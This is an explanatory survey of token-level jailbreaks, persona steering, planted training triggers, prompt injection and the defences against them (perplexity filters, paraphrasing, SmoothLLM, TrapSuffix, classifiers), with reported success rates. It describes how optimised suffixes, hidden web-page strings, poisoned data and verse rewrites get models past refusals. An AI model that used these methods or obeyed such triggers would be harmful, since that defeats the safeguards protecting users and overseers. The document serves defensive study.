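Symbols can therefore have strong effects without any readable words. But a search selected these symbols using the same model's weights, and only for a fixed, narrow task. Getting the model to promise a refund was much harder without letters, and the strings that worked often contained fragments of instructions, such as "Yes", "complete" and "bank details". Each string is also the result of a long search, so the figures for single strings are weak evidence of what most strings of that kind would do.

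Other strings changed the length of the reply. Geiping and colleagues optimised one string to make the model repeat a greeting, and it raised the average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019. The model soon stopped repeating the greeting and kept writing gibberish. They also found strings that made the model refuse whatever request came before them. The printed examples include readable words about weapons and crime, which probably helped to trigger the refusals.

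The closest these experiments came to producing a chosen tone was making a model open with an insult. Strings of 8 or 16 tokens made Llama 2 7B Chat begin its reply with a set swear phrase every time, and one string for the 13B model worked 43% of the time. Some of the Llama 2 strings included glitch tokens chosen by the search, but the experiment doesn't show whether the attack needed them. After the phrase, the models often returned to their usual manner. One reply from the 13B model continued with "This is a safe and respectful space!", and one from the 7B model continued with an apology and a refusal.

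Geiping and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Many of the strings open a bracket or quotation mark without closing it, so the model writes the forced text as if finishing the user's line, closes the bracket, and then answers as the assistant. If the strings had given the model a rude persona, it would have stayed rude. The search had optimised only the opening words, and in these cases the strings changed little else.

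### Persona as a direction in the model's activity

To produce a lasting character, a string would probably have to change whatever inside the model keeps its character stable. Researchers have begun to measure this. Work on persona vectors (2025) linked individual character traits to directions in a model's activations, much like the direction for refusal, and found that training can push a model along them in unexpected ways. Lu and colleagues used similar methods to define one direction for the assistant character as a whole:

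v = (average activation as the usual assistant) − (average activation while playing other roles)

If h is the model's activation during a reply, h · v measures how close the reply is to the assistant end. Adding a multiple of v to h pushes the model towards that end, and subtracting one pushes it away. Lu and colleagues did this at a middle layer, for every token.

Single answers show the results most clearly. Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger, a person who finds faults in software, and asked for its name. Without steering, it said that it was Qwen. When steered away from the assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to a god of code. The same kind of steering affected other models differently. Llama 3.3 70B took on human and nonhuman characters about equally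 often, while Gemma 2 27B rarely claimed to be human.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant was related to safety. They had Qwen play a role in a first exchange and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The choice of role also mattered. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

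They also showed that the direction helps to cause such answers. They set a minimum value τ for the position along v, and changed the activations whenever a reply fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one, τ is 5 and the current position is 2. The minimum is then −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. On prompts that told the model to play a character who would help with harm, this adjustment reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Without the adjustment, these prompts, which were readable instructions, succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful question alone. An attacker who wants a compliant character can therefore often get one by describing it.

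### Why steering is not the same as typing

The experiments don't establish that the right string could have the same effect as steering. A researcher who steers a model can add any multiple of the chosen vector v at any layer, whereas a user can only choose tokens, from which the model computes the activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, so a suitable one may well exist. But that number doesn't guarantee that any string moves the activations by the right amount in the right direction, for many different questions, without also making the model incoherent.

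Steering also acts on every token, while a string stays in one place and can affect later tokens only through attention, where it competes with everything else in the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along v, but hardly any of the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. A string in the first message might change the first reply and then lose its influence when the user asks about something else.

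If a string only weakened the assistant character, the prompt and the model's own tendencies would determine which character the model took on. To get a ship's cook every time, the string would also have to push the model towards that character.

The best counterargument is that an adversarial suffix weakened the refusal direction in a small model, so typed tokens can affect at least one direction of this kind. A sensible next experiment would be to search for tokens using the position along v as the target, rather than an opening such as "Sure". The search would need the model's weights, and a low position would still not prove that the model had adopted the intended persona.

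### Triggers that someone planted

Odd tokens can reliably control a model if someone has prepared the model to react to them. In a 2025 data-poisoning study, planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model that showed misaligned behaviour only when a trigger was present. This second result is closer to a persona because the trigger changed how the model behaved, not just whether it made sense.

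This works reliably because of how models are trained. Suppose someone trains a model on thousands of ordinary conversations and adds some in which the user's message contains the word "zorvex" and the assistant answers as a gruff ship's cook. Training rewards the model for predicting both kinds of reply, and the simplest way to do that is to learn to answer as the cook only when "zorvex" appears. If the examples cover many questions and many turns, the model can also learn to stay in character. A tester who doesn't know the word would see only the usual assistant.

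An optimised string has to work with associations the model already has. A planted trigger gets a new association through training, so almost any rare token or phrase will do. Rarity helps the attacker because a common word would set off the behaviour by accident and reveal it. The trigger affects only the altered copy, so "Zorvex" would do nothing to a model that had never seen the training examples, but its rarity can make it look like a discovery about language models in general.

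A token transferred between models can also act as a trigger. Developers sometimes add tokens from one model's vocabulary to another's, for instance to combine models that split text differently. They have to give each new token an embedding that suits the second model. An attack from 2026 uses a token designed to cause harmful behaviour after this transfer. Testing the first model may not reveal the problem, because the harmful effect appears in the second.

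Each of these attacks requires access before the user types anything. A poisoner must get documents into the training data, a trainer must control the examples or the weights, and someone who builds a harmful token must persuade a developer to use the vocabulary that contains it. An ordinary user of a chat service has none of this access, but could still come across a trigger that someone else had planted. A strange reply is only weak evidence of such a trigger, because glitch tokens, formatting faults and role play can also produce strange replies.

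### How to test for a persona

To test a claim that an unplanted string gives a model the persona of a gruff ship's cook, experimenters should put the string in the first message of, say, 200 new conversations. Each conversation should then continue for ten turns on unrelated topics such as tax forms, gardening and fractions. Experimenters should also switch off the service's memory and record the model version and system prompt.

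The other conversations would use the same questions. Some would have no added string, and others would have a random string with the same number and type of tokens. The experiment should use many random strings, because a single one may happen to have an effect. A shuffled copy of the original string would show whether the order matters, and a plain instruction to play the cook would show how well the model can play that role at all. For a "seed" with symbols, the experiment would also need to test the prose alone, the symbols alone, and the prose with unrelated symbols.

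People who don't know which version they are reading would then judge the replies, with the strings removed. They could choose the speaker from a list of ten characters that includes the ordinary assistant. If C_t is the share of replies at turn t that they attribute to the cook when the string is present, and R_t is the share with random strings, the effect is

E_t = C_t − R_t

Suppose C is 45% and R is 5% at the first turn, but by the tenth they are 7% and 5%. The string has then changed the tone of the first reply without giving the model a lasting persona. With 200 conversations in each group and true rates of about 10%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so the two-point difference at the tenth turn is not evidence of a lasting effect. The ten replies in a conversation influence one another, so the experimenters should not treat them as ten independent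 results.

A language model could help with the rating. Lu and colleagues used one to sort replies into full role play, partial role play (where the model still identified itself as an AI) and none. This distinction would be useful here because a model that calls itself an AI assistant and adds "arr" to every sentence has changed its tone but kept its identity. Human raters should check a sample from every condition and also look at the string. If they can guess "cook" from its fragments, the string works at least partly as a worded prompt.

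A persona may persist because of the model's own replies. Once the model has answered as a ship's cook, that answer becomes part of the context, which can lead the model to continue in the same voice. The experimenters could test whether the string or the reply sustains the persona by editing the conversation after the first turn. In one version, they would keep the string and replace the cook's answer with a plain one, and in the other, they would delete the string and keep the answer. If the persona persists only in the second version, the reply sustains it after the string triggers it.

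Finally, the experimenters must search for the string using different questions from those in the test, because a string may work only on the questions used to find it. They should also run a separate set of requests that the model normally refuses, with and without the string, because a model that plays a cook convincingly may still refuse them.

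## Which defences work against unusual inputs, and at what cost?

Filters that measure how strange a prompt looks catch most optimised gibberish, but they also flag code, typos and order numbers, and they miss readable attacks. Classifiers that judge whether a request or reply is harmful have done better in published tests, partly because they can work even when the input looks normal. Every defence has drawbacks, such as wrongly blocked requests, slower replies or a less capable model. Many defences also become much less effective once attackers adapt to them.

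### Measuring how strange a prompt is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If the model gave every token in a prompt a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity rises to 5,000 if each token's probability was 1/5,000.

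Because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, a short, unusual suffix may barely raise the perplexity of a long prompt. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each. If it follows a request of 20 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. If it follows 180 such tokens, the perplexity is only about 35. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches of text separately and blocks the prompt if the perplexity of any stretch is too high.

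Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes for five open-weight models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold just high enough to let every unmodified AdvBench request through. The plain filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes, and a filter with ten-token windows caught them all. But on average, the plain filter also blocked 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%.

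Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2 and found that nearly 90% of GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these were very short, whereas GCG prompts are lengthened by the suffix the attack adds. A small classifier that used both perplexity and length detected 355 of 359 GCG prompts. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, because their perplexity was as low as that of normal text.

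### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A single typo can be enough to trigger a perplexity filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best simple threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, which would block the second sentence.

They also found high scores for code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols and words in other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, adds web addresses. Identifiers such as order numbers are likely to score high too, because nobody can predict them. If a tokenizer groups random digits in threes, each group has a probability of about 1/1,000, which gives a perplexity of about 1,000.

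Rare languages are a problem for perplexity filters because the scoring model may have been trained on very little text in them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, did worse on multilingual text when it relied on GPT-2, a model trained mostly on English. A filter with the same weakness would wrongly block people who write in rare languages far more often than other users.

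### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then include 100 attacks, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so only 99 of the 10,098 prompts it flags, or about 1%, are attacks.

The plain filter in *Baseline Defenses* flags 6.3% of harmless prompts. At that rate, only about one alarm in 640 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag at most about one harmless prompt in 10,000.

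Refusing every flagged prompt therefore makes little sense. Jain and colleagues suggest passing such prompts to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users. However, a user who sends many strange prompts may be an attacker running a search or a programmer pasting in error messages all day.

### What a fluent attack costs

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues did this by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises:

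L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_perplexity

L_target is the usual loss on the agreeable opening, and α is the weight on fluency. At α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger values of α made the attack ineffective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, as 52% of attacks then succeeded and 32% passed the windowed filter. If these outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would both pass and succeed.

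In 2023, then, attackers who used GCG had difficulty producing fluent text. Other methods produce readable text from the start. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes low perplexity as a constraint that attacks must now meet in practice, and the 2024 paper notes that many jailbreak methods already include this constraint. In Google's tests, a perplexity filter worked very well against a search that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

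A perplexity filter can still be worth having because it may need hardly any extra computation if a provider builds it into its normal processing. The model already computes the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the filter can reuse. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* refines the idea by looking for individual adversarial tokens instead of judging the whole prompt, so a service could remove the suspicious part and answer the rest.

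### Changing the input before the model reads it

A service can also alter a prompt to break an attack that depends on exact tokens. The mildest method is text normalisation, which restores the usual tokens by replacing unusual characters with standard ones and deleting invisible ones. *SilverSpeak* (2024) explains that a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" but has a different code, so the tokenizer splits the word into more tokens, and less likely ones.

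Deleting variation selectors would remove the invisible suffixes that Gao and colleagues built from them, but it would also change how some emoji look. Carelessly deleting other invisible characters can damage text in languages that need them, such as Persian. Normalisation cannot stop a suffix made of ordinary letters and punctuation. It also leaves glitch tokens and typed special tokens in place, so these need other repairs, such as respelling glitch tokens and splitting special tokens.

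Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence by having ChatGPT rewrite each prompt before the target model received it. On Vicuna 7B, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. On Alpaca 7B it fell only from 96% to 88%, because paraphrasing can remove a suffix but that model complied with 95% of the requests even without one.

Rewriting prompts also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. ChatGPT, which did the rewriting, sometimes answered the prompt instead, which probably explains part of the loss. An attacker may be able to control the rewriting. With full access to a paraphrasing model, the researchers found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string.

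*Baseline Defenses* also tested randomly splitting the prompt into smaller tokens, which disrupts the attack suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%, but the success rate of unmodified requests rose from 6% to 11%. That increase fits the finding by Geh and colleagues that an unusual split can weaken refusal.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and uses the majority outcome. Best-of-N jailbreaking also uses random typing noise, but there it helps the attacker, who needs only one success. If an attack survives the noise in 20% of copies, at least one of ten copies will succeed 89% of the time, but a majority will succeed only 0.6% of the time. The defence takes more computation because the model has to process every copy.

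Du and colleagues compared some of these methods on three open-weight models. In their tests, the safety classifiers Llama Guard and WildGuard checked each request before it reached the model. The table averages the results across the three models. "All attacks" also includes two attacks that don't have their own column.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | Random search with a readable template | All attacks | Average delay |
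|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% | 85% | 53% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% | 85% | 36% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% | 51% | 23% | 38.8 s |
| Llama Guard | 12% | 31% | 40% | 26% | 0.4 s |
| WildGuard | 0% | 2% | 0% | below 1% | 2.3 s |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes but had no effect on the two attacks that rely on readable text. WildGuard did much better but needed about 29 gigabytes of memory. The comparison doesn't report how many harmless requests each defence blocked, which matters because a classifier that flagged everything would also reduce attack success to 0%.

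### Training a model to mislead the search

Training can build the defence into the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, that this adds little overhead per request but has to be repeated for every model. Jain and colleagues trained on attacks paired with refusals, using harmful prompts written by people because optimised strings take too long to find. GCG still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests. When the training also penalised harmful answers, the model responded to most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot".

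TrapSuffix, the method that Du and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to make the attacker's search go wrong. They chose 100 "trap" tokens that are rare in normal text, for example "String" without the space that usually comes before it. They then trained a small add-on to the model with four aims:

- A suffix with a trap token should have a lower loss than a random suffix, so that the search drifts towards the traps.
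- The loss with a trap token should still be high enough to make the harmful reply unlikely.
- The gradient should make trap tokens look like the best swaps.
- When a trap token is present, the model should give a harmless reply that contains no refusal.

Ordinary questions and answers in the training data help the model keep its other abilities. If the method works, a search either gets stuck or finds a suffix containing trap tokens, which the provider can recognise.

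The harmless reply is meant to cause a false success in attacks that stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear. Between 96% and 100% of the successes AutoDAN recorded on the three models were false. But an attacker who reads the replies would notice and continue the search.

The defence cut the average success rate across five attacks and three models from 53% to 1%. (The abstract's "below 0.01%" seems to be a mistake, since the results table gives the average as the fraction 0.01.) The 1% excludes successful attacks that contained a trap token. With those included, the models gave 124 harmful replies in 1,500 attempts (100 requests per attack and model), or about 8%. Of the 124, 109 followed a suffix with a trap token. One attack, designed to transfer between models, produced 91 of the harmful replies and succeeded on about 30% of its attempts.

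Recognising a trap token protects people only if the service acts before the reply reaches the user. But blocking every prompt that contains one would also block many harmless prompts. In a check on harmless text, at least 10% of the samples for Vicuna contained enough trap tokens to count as traceable.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG failed on all 25 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, and extending the search to 4,000 rounds did not help. These tests are weak evidence because they used few requests, and GCG had succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests to an undefended model in a related experiment.

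The transfer tests went in two directions. Suffixes optimised on the original models never succeeded on the defended versions. That may partly reflect the fact that the weights had changed, because the experiments don't include a copy trained only on ordinary data. In the other direction, Du and colleagues optimised suffixes on original and defended models and tried them on seven other models:

| Model used for the search | Success on four open-weight models: original → defended | Success on three closed models: original → defended |
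|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% → 8.0% | 15.0% → 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% → 14.5% | 10.3% → 10.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.0% → 7.8% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Defending the model used to search for suffixes therefore doesn't reliably protect other models. On GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the closed models, 3% to 11% of the suffixes from undefended models worked. There is no figure for the requests without suffixes, so it is unclear how much the suffixes contributed.

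TrapSuffix adds almost no delay and needs little extra memory. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.7 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna.

### Checking the reply instead of the prompt

An attacker needs a reply that makes sense, even if the suffix that produced it is gibberish. A classifier that reads only the reply can therefore stop a harmful answer whether it came from a glitch token, a GCG suffix or a made-up story. A classifier that reads the prompt is more vulnerable, because an attacker can optimise the string to fool the classifier as well as the model, as in the filter experiment in *Claudini*.

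*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that checks both prompts and replies. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution") and used language models to generate training examples from it. After each new token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers list GCG among the attacks that this approach mitigates.

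In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. However, the prototype they tested refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, tested automatically on questions about chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

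An attacker can get past a check that reads only the reply by asking for an answer in disguised language that looks harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

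To reduce the compute needed, they added a first check that reads activations the model already produces. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. This helps with the base-rate problem, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to another check instead of a refusal. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million, compared with about 10,000 in a million for the filter in the earlier example.

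In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on this system got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but they needed great effort and automated tools. All of these results come from Anthropic and concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the system would work on other harmful requests. A classifier for dangerous content also wouldn't prevent a glitch token from garbling a soup recipe, or three hyphens from producing a short story.

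### When attackers adapt to the defence

Many defences look strong because their developers tested them only on old attack strings or on a standard search with little computation. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original studies had mostly reported rates near zero. Against one of the 12, Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with an adapted one.

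Four of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were detectors that check for malicious prompts. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They did not test perplexity filters, Anthropic's classifiers or TrapSuffix, which appeared later. Du and colleagues tested TrapSuffix against informed attackers, but only with GCG, so a stronger adapted attack could give a very different result.

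Gradient-based search, the method behind GCG, was less dependable than some other attacks. Its success rate reached 96% against one defence, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning, but Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. People did best, together succeeding on 100% of a selected set of tasks and defences in a contest with more than 500 participants. An automated search that used a language model to revise its prompts succeeded on 69% of the same set. Because the 100% combines all the participants' successes, it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the automated search.

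## How do token-level attacks compare with worded jailbreaks and prompt injection?

Worded attacks usually take fewer resources and less access to the model than unreadable strings. But the broadest recent comparison of jailbreaks didn't test an optimised string on its own, so it doesn't show which kind works better. Prompt injection is a way of getting an attack to the model, and it can use either words or strings, so it isn't a third kind of attack.

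### Form, aim and route

"Token-level" describes the form of an input, "jailbreak" its aim, and "prompt injection" how it arrives, so one attack can be all three. Suppose the garden centre's chat model can read web pages, and its rules still allow only gardening. A customer asks it to summarise a page about roses, where an attacker has hidden an optimised string in white text on a white background. The string makes the model add a soup recipe to its summary. The attack is token-level because it depends on the particular tokens, a jailbreak because the model breaks its rules, and a prompt injection because the string came from the page rather than the customer.

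Changing one detail removes one label:

- If the customer types the string into the chat, the attack is a token-level jailbreak but not a prompt injection.
- If the page contains a plain sentence asking for a soup recipe, the attack is a jailbreak by prompt injection, but it isn't token-level.
- If the string makes the model praise one brand of rose food, the attack is a token-level prompt injection. It isn't a jailbreak, because the rules allow the model to discuss rose food.

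Success also means different things for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Xu and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the reply fulfils the original harmful request, however the attacker disguised it. A prompt injection succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction as if the user had given it, even if the instruction would be harmless coming from the user. Success rates for the two therefore can't be compared directly.

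### Thirteen jailbreaks on ten models

For their review, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreaks on ten models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG is in their list of known methods but not among the 13. The closest attack they tested is the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which puts a randomly searched string inside a long, readable template. The table compares it with four of the worded attacks:

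- PAIR has a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt.
- PAP rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal.
- ReNeLLM rewords the request and puts it inside an innocent-looking task, such as writing code.
- ActorBreaker works up to the request over several turns of conversation.

| | GCG (string alone) | String in a worded template | PAIR | PAP | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
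|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model's weights | Token probabilities | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat |
| Tokens used per success | | 458,000 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 8,600 | 120,000 |
| Average success on the model attacked | | 57.7% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Average success after transfer | | 43.4% | 28.4% | 35.8% | 32.3% | 30.6% |
| Successes prevented by Llama Guard (Mistral 7B; Llama 3 8B) | | 99%; 100% | 25%; 0% | 33%; 36% | 59%; 27% | 21%; 52% |
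| Visibility to people | | | | | | |
| Usefulness of the answer | | | | | | |

An empty cell means the review has no comparable figure. The success rates are averages over ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 3 235B. To test transfer, the researchers created prompts on DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, then tried them on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The review gives only the average for each attack, not a figure for each pair of models.

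The token counts in the table apply to Llama 3 8B only. They show tokens per success, which is the review's figure for tokens per request divided by each attack's success rate on that model. The string-and-template attack used 444,005 tokens per request and succeeded on 97% of requests, or about 458,000 tokens per success. The review describes the access this attack needs both as queries plus a substitute model and as full access to the weights. The table instead follows the original experiments, in which the search used token probabilities.

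The string-and-template attack succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six of the models and on at most 5% to the other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini, so its average success rate isn't typical of any model. ActorBreaker succeeded less often on the first six but worked on 25% to 73% of requests to the other four. A score of 0% may also depend on which requests are tested. On Qwen 2.5 Max, the string-and-template attack scored 0% with the HarmBench requests and 74% with a new set that the researchers wrote.

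The string-and-template attack transferred best, which is surprising because optimised suffixes often fail on other models. As with Llama 2, the readable template may explain much of the transfer. All three target models are small or medium-sized and open-weight, so the 43.4% is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on deployed models.

Llama Guard stopped nearly all of the string-and-template attacks but far fewer of the worded ones. It may have detected the harmful request rather than the strings, because the template leaves the request in plain words, whereas PAP and ReNeLLM rewrite it.

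The review also includes random typing noise, which it classes as token-level. This attack succeeded on only 18.1% of requests on average and on 4.1% after transfer. Those rates are much lower than the 89% that Hughes and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but the attack budgets differed. In the review, the attack used an average of 28,781 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B, far too few for the 10,000 attempts behind the 89% figure.

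Small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one attack works better than another. The review lists PAP's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 15% in one table and 32% in another, apparently for the same set of requests.

### Does the attack spoil the answer?

An attacker gains little if a jailbroken model complies but answers worse than usual. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss of quality in five Claude models at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences, and compared each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak.

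Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. If both models normally scored 80%, their scores would fall to about 54% and 74%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, which the model had to decode before answering. Attacks that added more tokens to the input tended to cause larger losses (correlation 0.69).

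GCG caused almost no loss of accuracy on any of the models, which makes sense because a suffix leaves the question unchanged. Unreadable strings don't seem to make answers worse, at least on short questions with one correct choice. But the models could answer these questions without a jailbreak, so the result doesn't show that GCG made a Claude model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

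### The poetry study

Readable attacks can work on deployed models without any search. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of two sets of poems on 25 models from nine providers. The tests used the providers' ordinary developer interfaces, with default safety settings and one attempt per prompt. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers in Italy had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems, which is more than the study covered.

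They wrote the first 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each describes a scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. Their harmless example describes a baker's oven and asks how to make a layered cake. On average across models, 62% of the poems got an unsafe reply, ranging from all 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro to none on GPT-5 nano. The researchers report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell from the 62% how much the verse contributed.

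The second experiment includes that comparison. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each of 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse under fixed instructions. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
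| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The increase in unsafe replies from 8.1% to 43.1% over 1,200 pairs is good evidence that the rewriting weakened refusals. But the effect was far from universal, despite the paper's title. GPT-5's rate rose only from 1.1% to 6.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%).

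Three language models judged the replies, and people checked a sample of 600. All three were also among the 25 models in the study, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The judges counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so the rates don't measure how often an attacker got a useful answer. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports a similar gap, 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse, using requests from the same collection and poems also written by DeepSeek-R1.

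The experiment also can't separate the effect of verse from that of metaphor or of rewriting in general. A later benchmark from the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that verse isn't essential. It used five other disguises for requests, such as a theological debate or a passage of bureaucratic language. Direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time, and disguised ones between 36.8% and 64.7% of the time. The benchmark covered 31 models, so it is probably the source of the newspaper's number.

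Like token-level attacks, poems change the wording of a request and try to keep the request itself the same. But hundreds of different poems worked, so the effect can't depend on particular tokens. Style seems to matter more, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion.

### Prompt injection against Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports three prompt-injection tests in which attackers could refine their attacks. In each, the model was working as an agent when it came across planted instructions. The table gives the results with reasoning switched on.

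| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Using a web browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 scenarios |

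In the first two settings, the safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming content, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, whatever form the attack takes.

Average success rates are low, but a few scenarios are much more vulnerable than the rest. In the computer test without safeguards, all 15 successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded on 7.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 0.54% across all scenarios.

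All 1,290 attempts in the browser test failed, but this is also weaker evidence than 1,290 independent failures would be, because attempts in the same scenario are not independent. If one scenario in 43 were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Still, the safeguards clearly helped. Opus 5 also did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on which 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded without safeguards.

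Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had optimised its coding attacks on earlier models, so the coding test partly measures how well those attacks transfer to a newer model. It optimised its computer-use attacks directly against the test scenarios.

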